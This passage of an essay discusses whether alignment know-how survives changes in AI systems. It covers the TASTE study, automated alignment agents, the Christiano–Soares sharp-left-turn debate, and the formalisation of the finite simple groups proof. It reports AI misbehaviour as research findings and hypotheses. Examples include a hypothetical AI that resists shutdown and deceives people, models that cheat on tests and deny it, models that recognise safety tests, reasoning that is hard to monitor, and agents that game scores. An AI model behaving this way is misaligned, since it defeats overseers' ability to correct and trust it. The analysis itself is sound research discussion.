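Just under a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, unclear text and unfamiliar papers, which a colleague can often clear up in a sentence. Another 44 per cent came from different expectations or priorities. Collins's gravitational wave physicists recognised a fringe paper without discussing it, so alignment researchers may have less collective knowledge to pass on than you would expect from their mentoring programmes. But ten people are a small sample, and they had only about ten minutes for each proposal, as a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* pointed out, so they might agree more about projects they knew well.

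To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points out of five above the other. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77 per cent of these choices, though this figure applies only to clear cases and is not a general measure of human taste. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent, and the other 18 scored within the range of chance. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the best would still have reached about 60 per cent in roughly four out of ten such tests. But Fable 5 may have had some real ability, since its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned at length instead of briefly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported a rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored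 below it.

Some of the models' trouble was specific to the test. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. Models that were given examples of the researchers' choices often learned only which techniques particular researchers liked. The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

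### Ten failures that have a score

AI agents do far better when they can measure whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

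The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks for a failure with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average does. For three benchmarks at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 and the geometric mean is 0.40. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

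The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for flattery to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). These methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven, after about six hours on average. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

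The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. A researcher given 150 tries might have done much better. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a laboratory could not have bought that many human attempts for the same money.

How the agents worked also bears on how much know-how people can write down. Each attempt began in a fresh session, so an agent's only record of its earlier attempts was a file of notes, and it could follow other agents' work only through their code and a shared forum. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper on its method, and a monitoring program rejected papers that left out a detail a reader would need to repeat the work. Everything that passed between agents was therefore explicit.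 However, the agents were all copies of the same model, so they already shared a large stock of unwritten skill.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a trial closer to industrial practice. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had been through the full process, closed 72 per cent. So an agent could get most of the measured benefit of the company's work without help from the people who had done it. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit may have missed other things the rest of the process was meant to achieve.

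### Where the judgment went

The two results are consistent because the agents' success depended on judgments that people had already made. Researchers had noticed each of the ten failures, decided that it mattered, and turned it into a test. Chen and colleagues then chose among the tests and checked them at length. A benchmark is in this sense a black box. Someone who couldn't have recognised a flattering model in conversation can use it to train a model to flatter less. The participants in *TASTE* had to guess which project would prove worth doing, with no score to check their guesses against.

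Two other studies support this explanation. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems, had a separate program write all the code, and let the models learn from the result of each experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing, though the uncertainty is wide (a factor of 1.15 to 4.4). *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely found the concrete approaches that researchers pursued, and expert reviewers marked the proposals down most on their chances of success. So models seem to be good at tactical taste when they get feedback, and weaker when they have to commit to a plan in advance.

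frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls jobs with an easily checked score "number-go-up tasks", and argues that handing them to agents would free people to decide which numbers matter. Some problems resist this treatment, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could produce badly misleading evidence that a system is safe even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. On tasks that people are bad at judging, nobody may notice the agents' mistakes.

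People already have trouble following what AI agents do when they carry out alignment research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run left a couple of hundred sets of code changes, written in dense jargon. Everything was on record, but researchers who read the changes often came away with wrong impressions because they lacked whatever they needed to make sense of them. The agents also tended to raise the score on a task while missing its spirit, because they lacked the researchers' sense of what the task was for.

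### What software changes

Tacit knowledge should be less of an obstacle in alignment work than in building lasers or warheads. A visitor to a laser laboratory had to notice the short lead to copy it, whereas someone who downloads a program gets every setting exactly, including those whose importance nobody has noticed. The Fogbank team had to rebuild a factory, but an alignment laboratory can keep old code, data and models indefinitely and rerun them.

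Experiments are cheap to repeat as well, at least on small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes agents that did 800 hours of research on another alignment problem for about $18,000, including the cost of training models. A team that can afford hundreds of attempts can find a missing detail by trial and error, as Pendray did with his ingots, without learning it from anyone. Training a leading model at full scale costs far too much for that, so developers have to judge from small experiments what will happen in a large one. That judgment is hard to acquire outside the few companies that do such training, and those companies have commercial reasons not to publish it.

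Perfect copies also help only people who are allowed to have them. The leading companies don't release the data or code they use for alignment, and many keep the weights private too. A group that downloads an openly released model gets its good behaviour without the skill that produced it, like a laboratory that buys a PCR machine. The group may need that skill as soon as it changes the model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, even when the people doing the training did not intend this.

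## Whether hands-on skill carries over when AI systems change in kind

Alignment researchers have gained most of their practical skill working on language models, and nobody knows how long developers will keep building them. Other industries have switched technologies often enough for management scholars to compare the firms that adapted with those that did not.

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished major technical changes that build on firms' existing skills, which they called competence-enhancing, from those that make such skills obsolete, which they called competence-destroying. They expected few new firms to enter an industry after a competence-enhancing change, but many to enter and established firms to leave after a competence-destroying one. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their article, reports that evidence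 from airlines, cement and minicomputers supported these basic hypotheses, although the airlines had no competence-destroying changes to study.

### Chip-making machines and the knowledge of how parts fit

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied changes that looked minor but ruined the leading firms. They distinguished knowledge of a product's parts (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts work together (architectural knowledge). A company that makes large ceiling fans knows about blades, motors and controls. A portable fan uses much the same parts, but they affect one another differently because the motor is smaller and sits in the room with the blade. After such a change, which Henderson and Clark call architectural, the company's component knowledge remains useful, but some of its architectural knowledge is wrong.

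The company may not notice, because its architectural knowledge has become habit. Once an industry settles on a design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together. They know which colleagues to talk to, which information to ignore and which fixes to try first, and they use this knowledge with as little thought as a cyclist gives to balancing. In the 1970s one carmaker used its traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new, stronger steel, and the bonnet vibrated with the engine in tests. The engineers then found that their methods had worked well with ordinary steel, although "no one knew quite why".

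Henderson and Clark tested their idea on photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. They collected the costs and sales of every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic optical technology hardly changed in that time, but engineers rearranged the machine's parts four times, and a new entrant took the lead each time.

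| Generation of machine | Leading firm and its share of sales | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, shows how skill with one kind of machine could mislead a firm building another. A contact aligner presses the mask against the wafer, which can damage the mask. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer, so the gap has to be exact and even. Kasper already had a mechanism for separating the two, but its accuracy had hardly mattered in a contact machine. The company modified the mechanism a little and sold the result as a proximity aligner. When customers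 complained of inaccuracy, Kasper blamed their processing errors, which it believed had been the main cause of trouble with its older machines. Its engineers also examined Canon's much better aligner and called it a copy of their own, because they judged it by the features that mattered in a contact machine. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for, so it can't show how common such failures are. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of management. Canon lost the lead but still sold a fifth of the scanners, so a firm could carry a good deal of skill from one generation to the next. The case is most useful for showing how people's expertise led them to explain a new machine's faults as familiar ones.

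### What AI researchers kept and what they lost

AI systems have changed in kind several times. In the 1980s, programmers known as knowledge engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Systems that learned from examples later made most of that work unnecessary. The craft in computer vision was designing features, the measurements a program takes from a picture, such as the direction of the edges in each small patch. In 2012 a neural network that learned its own features won the field's main contest. Its five guesses missed the right answer for about 15 per cent of the pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years most hand-designed features were obsolete.

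The 2012 result made one group's skills obsolete but increased the value of what another group knew, the researchers who had kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field ignored them. Both groups could still use what they knew about collecting labelled images and testing a program on examples not used to build it. Even the knowledge engineers' craft has partly come back, because companies that write constitutions for their models again have to get people to state what good judgment requires.

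Learning from human preferences remained useful through a larger change in AI systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind trained reward models on people's choices between short clips of simulated robots and video games. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The general method worked again on language models, but its details did not carry over, as the long list of settings needed to reproduce OpenAI's summarising models shows. Judging the results also took different skills, because a false answer may read well, whereas anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip. The early work gave some warning of this problem. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Developers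 had this harmless example of a system winning approval by looking good years before OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering chatbot, but the example evidently did not prevent the later failure.

Methods for studying a network's internals carried over unevenly from image models to language models. Researchers on image models would find the pictures that most strongly activated one unit, and they could do the same with passages of text. They also generated artificial pictures that activated the unit even more, by repeatedly making small changes to each pixel. That worked less well on language, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers had already seen in image models that one unit may respond to several unrelated things. They found the same in language models, where they needed new tools to separate the meanings.

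Descriptions of problems seem to last longer than settings or tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems, including how to avoid harmful side effects and reward hacking, before anyone had built a chatbot of today's kind. Evaluators still test for reward hacking ten years later.

This record is fairly encouraging about whether broad methods carry over, though people are more likely to remember the methods that survived. It is less informative about danger, because when a technique failed on a new kind of system, researchers could see the failure, switch the program off and try again.

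### The case for practising on each generation

Christiano uses "prosaic" for advanced AI that developers might build without any new ideas about how intelligence works. In 2016 he argued that alignment researchers should study this possibility first. If the most likely design has probability p, and work on it would be useless for any other design, researchers who work on it now would need at most 1/p times as much work, on average, as researchers who knew in advance which design would be built. At a probability of 25 per cent, that is at most four times as much. The actual figure would probably be lower, because different designs are likely to share techniques.

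Christiano made his fullest case for learning by trial and error in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts that developers must succeed on the first "critical" try, when a failure would be catastrophic, but argues that they can learn from earlier failures. He says researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study in advance whether a system might behave well only to deceive its developers. He also sees no need for a drastic jump from training weak systems to trusting strong ones, because developers can keep training as capability gradually rises.

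In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says he wants only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. He contrasts this with MIRI's idea of success, which he understands as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. On his view, the skill has to carry over only to the next generation, which can then help with the one after, rather than all the way from today's chatbots to the most powerful systems anyone will ever build.

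Christiano argues for deliberate practice and does not claim that ordinary product development will teach developers what they need. He concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until too late. A company may therefore neglect deliberate practice while its products sell well. For some of the most important questions, he expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of feedback.

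### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thinks that practice on weaker systems will give developers false confidence. In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, he tells a story about an imaginary company, OpenMind, which goes roughly as follows.

1. OpenMind trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that the staff describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and gives good answers to moral questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy.
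2. At some point the AI becomes able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".
3. Its abilities hold up in the new fields, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
4. Its good behaviour does not hold up, because nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers intended. For most goals it might have, being shut down would get in the way, so it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people where that helps.

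Soares bases the story on human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave more descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to avoid it. He does not think the turn requires an AI that improves itself, since humans outstripped other animals without redesigning their own brains.

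Soares compares alignment to mastering any other science, except that people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with generally intelligent systems. He does not consider it impossibly hard. If he is right about the timing, nobody can safely acquire the hands-on skill that would matter most. In a follow-up, Soares argues that most current research neglects the sharp left turn.

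Yudkowsky makes a related point about techniques in *AGI Ruin* (2022). For decades, most neural networks passed each unit's signal x through the sigmoid function,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Training sends a correction backwards through the network, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of the sigmoid function, which is never more than 1/4. Leaving aside the network's adjustable weights, ten layers shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its size, since (1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095. ReLU, which replaced the sigmoid, is just max(0, x), and its slope is 1 whenever x is positive. Simple as it is, researchers took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects developers to make the first critical try with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, because they will not yet have found the simple and robust methods. His example also gives some support to Christiano, since researchers established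 the value of ReLUs by training networks and seeing what worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but cannot bring back for repair. In their view, if a superhuman AI had the wrong goals, nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

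### Replies and a possible middle position

Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy because developers can shape training on purpose, so he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that if breeders had selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people today would quite likely have both traits. Soares grants that developers who foresee a difficulty have a better chance than natural selection had, but he doesn't find current proposals promising.

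The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, part of a series on how to build increasingly powerful AI safely. He hopes to control AI systems' motives and options well enough for people to use the systems' labour. That plan, like Christiano's, relies on each generation being safe enough to help with the work. If Carlsmith is right that a system can be safe without closely sharing human motives, developers can aim for a wider range of motives. They would still have to produce them in systems more capable than those they practised on.

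Christiano's 2022 post also drew criticism. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* calls the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets" and mostly sides with the Poets, though it is quite uncertain on many points. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* considers the claim that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, which is the opposite of Soares's view. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines. A system might keep its good behaviour if people check it constantly, but not if it learns and acts alone for long periods. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* ends up mostly pessimistic.

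Both sides agree that a catastrophic failure would allow no second attempt. They disagree about whether the first system that could fail this way will resemble the ones people have practised on. Christiano expects successive improvements to a familiar kind of system, much like a series of improved contact aligners. Soares expects a new kind of machine that OpenMind's staff will mistake for a familiar one, as Kasper's engineers did with Canon's aligner. Nuclear weapons provide some evidence for each side, since nearly all the first tests worked, but designers trusted their codes only for designs close to ones already tested. The comparison is limited because an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested, and a bomb does not.

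### Which methods lasted into 2026

Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016) considered an alignment method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to think of a particular strategy. This rule fits the evidence of the past year rather well.

Protection against misuse has improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Developers had evidently carried over or improved some of their skill in defending a model against its users, though this is different from skill in giving it good goals.

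Training against cheating may have improved too. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models in a set of cybersecurity tests had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The tests may not be comparable, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but Christiano would expect an improvement if developers learn from failures they can see.

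In the same month, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) gave a reason to doubt such results, reporting that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. A model that cheats less in a test may have learned not to cheat, or may only have learned to recognise tests. Experience with older models could mislead testers, because a clean result used to be better evidence of good behaviour. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but a more capable model may notice subtler clues.

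Reading a model's written reasoning is a much more recent skill. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described it as a new and fragile opportunity to catch a model that intends to misbehave. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less for people with this skill to examine.

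Specialists had predicted some of this. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, described how oversight methods might degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties these methods rely on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. A correct warning shows that experience has some value, but only limited value, because experts can know that a skill is about to fail without having another to replace it.

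The two methods that have lost value both depended on something models could not do. Behavioural tests were more informative when models could not recognise them, and reading a model's reasoning works best when the model cannot solve the problem without writing it down. Methods that change what a model tends to do have perhaps kept more of their value, but researchers judge this partly with behavioural tests, which have become less reliable.

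### Observations that would favour one side

Soares has said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He did not name the thresholds but hoped he would recognize them when he saw them. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no sharp left turn has followed. I think this counts somewhat against him, though mathematics may be too different from the kind of ability he had in mind. Good answers to moral questions would not persuade him, because he predicted that weaker systems would give them. He admits the awkward consequence that people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting him until it is too late.

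Developers could still get better evidence by testing a method on a new model before adjusting it. Suppose a training method cuts cheating on the old model from 40 per cent of tasks to 10 per cent, a 75 per cent reduction. The developers apply it unchanged to the new model, and cheating falls from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, a 30 per cent reduction. The method has kept 30/75, or 40 per cent, of its effect. Christiano's view would gain support if methods repeatedly kept a large share of their effect across real changes in design, particularly if models could not recognise the tests and new failures first appeared in mild forms. Soares's view would gain support if several unrelated methods lost most of their effect at once, just as a model became much more capable outside its training, and no milder failures had come first.

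The history of aligners also suggests comparing people. An experienced alignment team and a capable team from another field could each try to correct the same faults in a small version of a new kind of system. If the experienced team finished sooner, its experience would have carried over. If it finished later, or confidently blamed the wrong cause as Kasper did, laboratories would have reason to include some newcomers in the team that checks the full-sized system.

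## What theory can carry, and the skill that theory itself needs

If alignment skills may stop working when AI systems change, researchers have a reason to turn those skills into theory while they still work. A theory is a set of general statements that people can use to predict what will happen in untried cases. Anyone can copy it, and it need not depend on one machine. But using a theory also takes skill, which physicists and mathematicians have often learned from one another.

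### How a theory can hold know-how

The case for theory goes in three steps.

1. With a theory, people know which variables to write down. A builder who understands inductance can tell others to keep a laser's lead short, and smiths can now specify the trace elements in wootz steel.
2. People can replace many cases with a few statements. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle covers every speed and every angle of tilt, which no list of examples could do.
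3. People can work out where a method should stop working. Anyone who knows the slope of the sigmoid function can predict trouble in a network with many layers before building one.

Knowing where a method stops working matters most when the technology changes, because habits don't come with stated limits. Kasper's engineers had no warning that their habits might fail when they moved from contact aligners to proximity aligners.

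In most of these cases, though, the theory came after the practice. People rode bicycles and forged patterned swords without it. Theory is also little help with a variable nobody has thought of. The makers of Fogbank, for example, had modern chemistry but still missed an impurity.

Wigner wrongly predicted that the atomic bomb would be easy to design once the material existed. Physicists could use theory to calculate how an object with given properties would behave, but they still had to work out how to make it. Theorists also lacked some of the skill they needed in their own subject. They had the equations but relied on Geoffrey Taylor's sense of which parts mattered.

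### Diagrams that spread from person to person

The physicist George Gamow liked to joke that he could do his job lying on a couch with his eyes closed. Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, calls this a bad model of how theoretical physicists work. His book *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) traces how one method of calculation spread after the Second World War.

Richard Feynman devised his diagrams for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. Calculations in this theory had so many terms that physicists easily lost track of them. Feynman drew each term as a small diagram of lines meeting at points. Each line and point stands for a definite mathematical expression, so a physicist who has drawn all the diagrams of a given size knows all the terms to add. Each extra pair of points makes a diagram's contribution smaller by a factor of roughly 137, so the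 simplest diagrams usually matter most.

Feynman presented his diagrams to 28 theorists at an inn in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948. According to *Drawing Theories Apart*, a Physics Today review of Kaiser's book, few of them understood him, and he was slow to publish. Freeman Dyson, a young British physicist who had spent a lot of time with Feynman, worked out general rules for using the diagrams. Dyson's articles appeared in 1949, some months before Feynman's.

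Dyson arrived at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the autumn of 1948. Its director, Oppenheimer, had just increased the number of postdoctoral theorists by 60 per cent. Their new building was unfinished, so they all shared one big office, according to Kaiser's lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare. They learned the diagrams from Dyson and practised on problems together. After a year or two they took jobs at other universities and taught their own students. Most of the early American users had learned from someone in this network.

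The diagrams kept spreading unevenly even after the articles came out, so a shortage of reading material could explain only the first year or so. Soviet physicists could get the journals but had very little contact with Western colleagues, and they took up the diagrams more slowly. Japanese physicists were also rather isolated, yet they adopted the diagrams quickly. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga's group in Tokyo had already developed a closely related theory, so its members had much of the skill needed to use the articles. The bomb programmes and the rediscovery of artificial radioactivity at Berkeley fit the same pattern, in which documents are more useful to people who already have related skills.

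The rules were completely explicit, but knowing them did not guarantee correct answers either, even for experts. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, who had both been postdocs at the Institute, published a long calculation of the electron's magnetism. One coefficient came out as −2.973. The error went unnoticed for seven years, until other physicists found that the coefficient should have been −0.328, about a ninth of the size.

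### Cambridge coaches and Einstein's paper

Andrew Warwick's *Masters of Theory* (2003) describes how Victorian Cambridge trained its mathematical physicists. Students preparing for the university's mathematics examination paid private coaches, who taught them in small classes and drilled them on difficult problems against the clock. Edward Routh, the most successful coach, taught more than 600 students between 1855 and 1888, and more than two dozen of them came top in the examination. Warwick argues that working with equations on paper is itself a skill that students acquire through years of practice and correction.

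That training affected how people read new theories. James Clerk Maxwell had been through it himself, but when he published his treatise on electricity and magnetism in 1873, Cambridge readers found it very hard to follow, and coaches and lecturers had to work out how to teach it. A generation later, Ebenezer Cunningham was one of the first people in Britain to take up Einstein's 1905 German paper on relativity. He could follow the mathematics well, but he took the paper as a contribution to a Cambridge theory in which all matter was made of electricity in an invisible ether. Einstein had called the ether superfluous, but only in a sentence or two, and this did not change Cunningham's mind because he had been trained to use such equations to describe the ether.

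### The enormous theorem

Mathematicians have come close to losing a large piece of theory, the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks unchanged. Every finite group is built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

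The theorem classifying the finite simple groups takes one sentence to state, but its proof runs to perhaps 15,000 pages in some 500 articles by about 100 people. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, found that the methods circulated mainly through conversation and teaching, and that the printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments people had already settled in person. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, report that the US Air Force paid $133,500 for a year-long programme of visits on group theory at Princeton in 1968–69, and they think the work would have taken much longer without such meetings.

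Outsiders had trouble even checking the articles. Paul Fong reviewed a 260-page paper co-written by his former teacher, and admitted in the published review that he had not followed all the details. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell recount in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that the field relied a good deal on the reputation of whoever had written a proof. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the last stage, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. One part turned out to have a serious gap, which two mathematicians closed in 2004 with more than a thousand further pages.

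By then the specialists were worried instead that, although the articles were safe in libraries, only a shrinking group knew how to find the right ones and fit them together. Steingart called this a threat of "uninvention", a word borrowed from MacKenzie and Spinardi. In 2015 Scientific American reported that perhaps four living people understood the proof, the youngest of them 66. One of the four, Stephen Smith, said that they could die, retire or forget.

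As a remedy, Gorenstein and two colleagues had started a second-generation proof in 1982, which would put the whole argument in order and in one place, in 3,000 to 4,000 pages. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the eighth in 2018, with at least two more to come. It was hard to recruit younger people, who mostly thought the theorem was finished. Smith and three others published a 350-page outline of the whole proof in 2011. So the experts wrote down much of what they feared losing, but it took them decades, and they needed the original skill to do it.

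### Dozens of agents and 24 days

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a fully computer-checked version of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The result has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 3,000 for each page of the original.

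The agents found many mistakes in the published record. Most were misprints, wrong table entries or conditions an author had forgotten to state, but 34 needed real attention. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true but the published proof was wrong. The project had to prove it another way.

This is a rare independent check on expert judgment. Group theorists had long said that their papers were full of "local" errors that would not affect the final list. They couldn't prove this, and John Thompson, one of the best of them, said he would have no chance of finding a group they had missed. Like the nurse and the lime-kiln operator, they could in a way offer only a feeling, but the list was right.

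An earlier project shows what kind of knowledge the articles had taken for granted. By August 2026, *FormaTheoria*, a system developed mainly at Tsinghua University, had proved four of the theorems leading to the classification. According to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩 2026), authors had left out conditions they had stated earlier, or expected readers to see that two different definitions were equivalent. Specialists filled these gaps as they read, often without noticing. Almost all of this was relational tacit knowledge, and a person or an AI system had to write it out to translate the proofs into Lean.

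The agents had more than documents to work from when they rebuilt the theory. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a blueprint that the agents received at the start, drawn from 139 papers and books. The blueprint showed how the pieces fit together, which was the knowledge the retiring experts had been afraid of taking with them. *FormaTheoria* (2026) thanks Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the four veterans, for their discussions. The agents also had a large amount of mathematical skill from their training, in a form that people can't read. Still, the work did not require anyone to spend years as Gorenstein's student first.

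### What a checked proof keeps

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such a proof preserves the theorem's truth and every condition it depends on, so a mathematician in 2080 will not need to rely on anyone's reputation to accept the steps.

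She will need to know what the statement means, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem which looks right and is false. It says that for whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean these whole numbers include zero, and 0 + 0 = 0, so the kernel would reject any proof of this statement. But it cannot check whether a statement matches what the writer meant. The definitions that give the classification's statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines. Axiom's agents were able to prove the theorem, which is strong evidence that these definitions are right, since a wrong list would most likely have been impossible to prove complete.

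Formal proofs also need maintenance. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) combined Axiom's work with a second large library to prove a famous result about the Monster group. The two libraries needed different versions of Lean, so Guu's team had to convert one library. The libraries also described the same algebra in different coordinates, and the team had to prove that the two descriptions matched. Guu concludes that the shortage is now of maintainers who can judge whether an update has changed what a definition means. NASA's engineers found a similar problem with the F-1 engine, whose seals had rotted although its metal had lasted.

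The most important omission is probably the reason the proof works. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that a theorem is correct from knowing its proof, which includes grasping its overall shape and being able to carry out the key steps. They think this ability is often partly tacit. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying simple groups from an operation that undoes itself when repeated and everything that commutes with it. Much of the classification grew from that suggestion. Axiom's code contains about two million declarations, and the kernel treats the ones that express Brauer's idea the same as the ones that do routine arithmetic. A reader who wants to attack a related problem needs to know which declarations express the idea. Axiom's map of 100 milestones helps, but people had to decide what counted as a milestone.

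Mathematicians disagree about how much formalising mathematics helps people understand it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, discusses the complaint that the hundreds of proofs OpenAI released in October give no insight. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main library, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalising it. Both can be right, because Nuccio describes what happens to a person who does the formalising, and in Axiom's project agents did most of it.

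### Agent foundations as a store of know-how

*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI in 2018, is the best-known defence of agent foundations. In it, people build aircraft and want to reach the Moon, but have no calculus and no theory of gravity. A small institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever, assuming that the Earth is perfectly round and has no air. A critic objects that no real rocket will fly in such conditions. The institute's researcher answers that the institute is trying to become less confused, and that people who can't solve the simple case don't understand the real one.

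The cannonball problem has a short answer. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and R the Earth's radius, the speed is

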